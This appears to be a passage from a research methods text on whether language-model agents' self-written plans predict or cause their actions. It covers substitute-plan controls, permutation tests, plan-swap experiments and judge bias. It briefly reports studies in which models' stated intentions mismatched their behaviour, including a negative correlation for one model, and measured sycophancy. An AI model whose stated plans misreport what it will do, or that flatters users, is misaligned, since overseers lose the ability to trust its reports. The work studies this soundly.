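The next step is to give the forecaster a substitute for the real plan. These controls need no new test runs because the agent's run doesn't change.

| Substitute plan | What it has in common with the real plan | Explanation ruled out if the real plan gives better forecasts |
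|---|---|---|
| From another run by the same agent on the same task | The task and the agent's habits | The plan shows only what this agent tends to do on this task |
| From another agent on the same task | The task | The plan shows only the obvious path |
| Generic plan from a model that will not do the task | The task as an outsider would describe it | Any sensible list of steps would have helped as much |
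| Equal-length plan by the same agent for another task | Length, format and writing style | Extra text, or a style that identifies the agent, is enough |

Comparing the substitutes with each other is also useful. If a plan from another run by the same agent gives better forecasts than a different agent's plan, the difference comes from something particular to the agent. If the two give equally good forecasts, and both are better than having no plan, they probably contain the same information about the task.

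A forecaster trained on real plans will rely too much on plans substituted from other runs. Suppose an agent picks one of two routes at random and follows its plan 90% of the time. Seeing the real plan reduces the forecaster's average loss from 1 bit to 0.47. A substitute plan names the wrong route half the time, so a forecaster that still gives it 90% confidence has an average loss of 1.74 bits. The swap therefore raises the loss by 1.27 bits, although the real plan had reduced it by only 0.53. Training a new forecaster on the substitute plans fixes this, because it learns to ignore them and its loss returns to 1 bit.

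### A permutation test

A permutation test shows whether plans match their own runs more often than expected by chance. For example, an agent might attempt one task ten times, planning route A in five runs and route B in the other five. It takes each route five times, and its action matches its plan in 8 of the 10 runs. If the plans had no connection with their own runs, every way of assigning the ten plans to the ten runs would be equally likely.

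There are 252 ways to choose which five runs receive the A plans. One of them gives 10 matches. Another 25 give 8 matches, because any of the five A plans can be swapped with any of the five B plans. Nine matches are impossible, since misplacing an A plan also misplaces a B plan. The probability of 8 or more matches is therefore 26/252, or about 0.10, which is weak evidence. With two such tasks, 876 of the 252 × 252 = 63,504 arrangements give at least 16 matches out of 20, so the probability falls to about 0.014.

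The shuffling has to stay within one agent's runs on one task. Suppose an agent planned and took route A in every run of the first task, and route B in every run of the second. All 20 actions match their plans. If the shuffling crossed tasks, the probability of 20 matches would be only 1 in 184,756, so the result would look extraordinary. Shuffling within each task always gives 20 matches, so the probability is 1, and the test correctly provides no evidence that the plans predict more than the obvious path does.

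To test whether agents chose a planning style to suit each task, Oota and colleagues reassigned the declared styles among tasks 5,000 times and compared success rates. No combination of benchmark and model did reliably better than its shuffled versions (the lowest one-sided p-value was 0.094). This tests whether the plan fits the task, but a forecaster who already knows the task needs to know whether the plan fits the particular run.

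The test also assumes the runs are interchangeable apart from their plans. If the provider updated the model halfway through, early plans might match early runs for that reason alone, so shuffling within batches that ran at the same time is safer. For plans with many possible routes, the researcher can replace the count of matches with the gain in logarithmic score. The size of that gain still needs reporting, because with enough runs even a negligible connection will produce a tiny p-value.

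### Swapping the plan the agent reads

To find out whether a plan causes an action, the researcher has to change the plan and let the agent act. The replacement plan should come from another run of the same agent from the same starting point, name the other route, and appear where the agent's own plan would have been.

Deleting an agent's plan can understate how much the plan affects its actions. Li, Ning and Kong wrote pairs of plans that differed only in the phrase specifying which item to look up first. On shop tasks, Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Removing the A-first plan changed the rate by only 6 points, while replacing it with the B-first plan changed it by about 91. The "default trap" in their title is the mistake of concluding from the 6-point change that plans have little effect on the agent.

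The B-first result shows a larger effect than the results for coding agents, some of which kept to their habits when Liu and colleagues reordered their plans. But looking up B before A doesn't hurt the agent's performance, while patching a bug before reproducing it might. Luna also received the plans as developer instructions, and in a separate experiment a single sentence stating the priority moved choices by 87 to 100 points on shop and airline tasks. The study is strong evidence that agents follow an instruction about which harmless step to take first, but it doesn't test whether an agent follows a plan of its own over many steps.

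In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key and reach a goal. They transplanted part of the model's own reasoning from one decision into the prompt for another, then made the model choose a move immediately. In 396 such pairs, the average probability of the move that went with the transplanted reasoning was 60% to 67%, depending on how much reasoning they used, compared with 13% to 17% for the move the model had originally made.

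The borrowed reasoning may have described a different position on the grid, so the model might have moved as it did because it was using the wrong location, not because it was following a stated intention. Borrowing reasoning from the same starting point avoids this problem.

If the reasoning an agent wrote before its plan argues for route A and stays in the prompt, the agent may take route A even after the researcher swaps in a plan for route B. In Okcu and colleagues' data, 753 decisions contained an explicit statement of the chosen move. In nearly all of them, the model would have given the same answer if forced to choose earlier, typically 523 tokens before the statement. The choice stated in a plan can therefore be settled by earlier text. Swapping the plan alone, and then both the plan and the reasoning, would show which of them matters.

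### What asking for a plan changes

Asking an agent for a plan may change how it behaves, in which case a forecast based on the plan would not apply to agents that are not asked for one. A researcher can test for this by comparing three conditions. In the first, the agent does the task without being asked for a plan. In the second, the agent writes a plan, which stays in its context while it does the task. In the third, the researcher starts two copies of the agent from the same prompt. One copy writes a plan and stops, and the other does the task without being asked for a plan or shown one.

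In the withheld condition, the copy that writes the plan and the copy that acts share only the model and the prompt, so the plan can show what the agent tends to do on that task but cannot record a random choice made by the acting copy. A forecaster who had already seen enough runs from the same prompt would learn nothing from the plan. Because the acting copy is an ordinary run with no plan requested, one set of runs can serve both the withheld condition and the condition with no plan.

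Suppose an agent chooses routes A and B equally often on a task, both in its plans and when it acts without one. If it follows a plan in its context 95% of the time, plan and action match in 95% of runs when the plan is kept but only 50% when it is withheld, so the plan is influencing the agent's choice. Suppose another agent nearly always takes route A on half the tasks and route B on the rest, and its plans reflect this. Plan and action could then match 95% of the time whether the plan is kept or withheld, and the plan would describe a tendency the agent has even without reading it.

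In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with stated intentions instead of plans. They asked 11 models how they intended to behave in a specific kind of situation, then tested them. When the answers stayed in the conversation during the test, they correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for sycophancy (here, going along with others' answers) and 0.22 for risk-taking in a card game. When the test took place in a separate conversation, the correlation collapsed for sycophancy but persisted for honesty. The stated intention therefore seems to have predicted sycophancy mainly because the model could read it.

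Kocielnik and colleagues also found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, which shifted either their answers or their behaviour. The averages don't show how much the models differed. Across all tasks, the same-conversation correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a forecaster who relied on Sonnet's stated intentions would have done worse than one who ignored them.

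Withheld statements can still improve a forecast. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and asked separate copies factual questions about the grid, such as whether there was a wall to the left. They used the answers to predict whether the model was about to switch from a good move to a bad one. A forecaster based on behaviour alone had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.273, where 1 is perfect. Adding the answers raised this to 0.334, a gain of 0.061 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.123). The answers came from only 46 decisions and were not plans, but this is the right kind of comparison because it measures what a withheld statement adds to a behavioural baseline.

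*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides related evidence that written text affects a model's actions more than information it holds only internally. Beliefs about an opponent influenced the model's moves more when they appeared in the prompt than when they were present only in its activations. The written beliefs did not consistently lead to better results.

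The available comparison for self-written plans measures success rates, which changed little in the study by Oota and colleagues. On Mind2Web, plans lowered the share of steps the agents got right by about 3 points for all three models. But success is a poor measure of whether a plan changed the agent's route, because both routes at a fork may work. Plans can also change how much work an agent does. Gemini 3.8 Flash used about 50% more tokens on complete airline tasks when Li, Ning and Kong supplied it with plans, while its success rate hardly changed.

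Some of these effects could come from adding any text at all. Okcu and colleagues found that inserting a neutral sentence into the reasoning changed the model's preferred move 9.6% of the time. An experiment therefore needs a condition in which the agent reads irrelevant text of the same length. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, gave shop agents either a prewritten plan for the task or an equal number of shuffled words from the shop's policy. The plan raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points more than the shuffled words did (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). The shuffled words had an estimated effect of 1.9 points compared with no added text. A coherent plan for another task is a stricter control, because an agent can probably disregard shuffled words more easily, but such a plan may also mislead the agent.

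### Reading the pattern of results

No single comparison is enough to identify the explanation. The table applies only if the forecasters are good enough to use the plans and the differences are larger than the noise.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The plan improves on the task-only baseline, but another agent's plan does so equally well | The plan describes the obvious path |
| The plan improves on the task-only baseline, but the gain vanishes once the forecaster has the agent's history | The plan reveals the agent's habits |
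| The plan improves on the history baseline, and a plan from another run by the same agent does equally well | The plan reveals a tendency on this task that the history forecaster missed |
| The plan improves on the history baseline, but the gain vanishes when the forecaster reads a plan from another run | The plan contains information about this particular run |
| The gain over history is present when the plan stays in context and vanishes when it is withheld | The agent is responding to the plan, or to reasoning kept with it |
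| The gain is equally large when the plan is withheld | The plan reports a tendency and need not influence the agent |
| The agent follows a swapped-in plan for the other route | The plan's text causes the choice of route |
| Deleting the plan changes little, but the opposite plan changes a lot | The plan can steer the agent but agrees with its default |
| An irrelevant text of equal length changes behaviour as much as the plan | The added text matters, not the steps in the plan |
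| Nothing improves the forecast, although repeated runs take different routes | The plan is too vague, the agent ignores it, or the forecaster cannot interpret it |

Several explanations can be partly true. Suppose the real plan improves on the history baseline by 0.30 bits, and a plan from another run by the same agent improves on it by 0.20 bits. About two-thirds of the gain then reflects the agent's tendencies on the task, and the remaining 0.10 bits are specific to the run.

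A plan can also influence actions without improving a forecast, as it would if Luna nearly always wrote the A-first plan for itself.

### How the experiment can fail

The most common problem is likely to be too few tasks on which runs actually take different routes. If nine of ten plans name route A and nine of ten runs take it, randomly shuffling the plans among the runs would produce a perfect match 1 time in 10, compared with 1 in 252 when the routes are evenly divided. A study full of such tasks could miss a strong connection between plans and actions. Researchers should report how often runs diverged when the agent made no plan, so that readers can judge whether the plans were useless or the test could not have detected their value.

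Some runs will take neither expected route, and leaving them out would distort the result. On airline tasks, an agent built on GPT-5.4 mini started with neither of the two expected lookups in 29% of runs without a plan, but in only 5% of runs with the B-first plan. Part of the plan's effect was therefore to make the agent more likely to start with one of the two expected lookups.

Agents may also revise a plan during the run. Suppose researchers give an agent a plan for route B in 100 runs. In 30 runs it rewrites the plan and takes route A, and in 65 of the other 70 it takes route B. If the researchers excluded the runs with rewritten plans, they would conclude that the agent follows 93% of the plans it receives, when the correct figure is 65%. The analysis of a swap should therefore use the plan the agent started with, though forecasts of later steps can use the revised one.

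A judge who sees the plan while labelling actions can overstate how well the two agree. For example, a judge who has read "reproduce the bug" in the plan is more likely to label an ambiguous script as a reproduction test. If 20 of 100 actions are ambiguous, only 10 of those match the plan, and the judge labels all 20 as matching, measured agreement will be 10 percentage points too high. The plan swap won't reveal this error, because the labels are already biased towards the real plan. The judge should label the actions without seeing the plan, and a separate program can then compare the labels with the plan. Liu and colleagues similarly hid their automatic labels from the people who labelled the same actions by hand to check them. Oota and colleagues hid the record of the agent's actions from the model that rated the quality of its plans.

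Contaminated tasks, whose solutions the agent saw in training, can distort these experiments in two ways. The agent may remember the published fix and take the same route every time, so the task no longer tests a choice between routes. Memory can also make an early plan look like foresight. If the plan names the faulty file before the agent has opened anything, and nothing in the task description points to that file, the agent may be remembering the solution. New tasks are the best protection. Where those are unavailable, researchers can rename files or rearrange the code, then check whether the agent still plans and acts in the same way.
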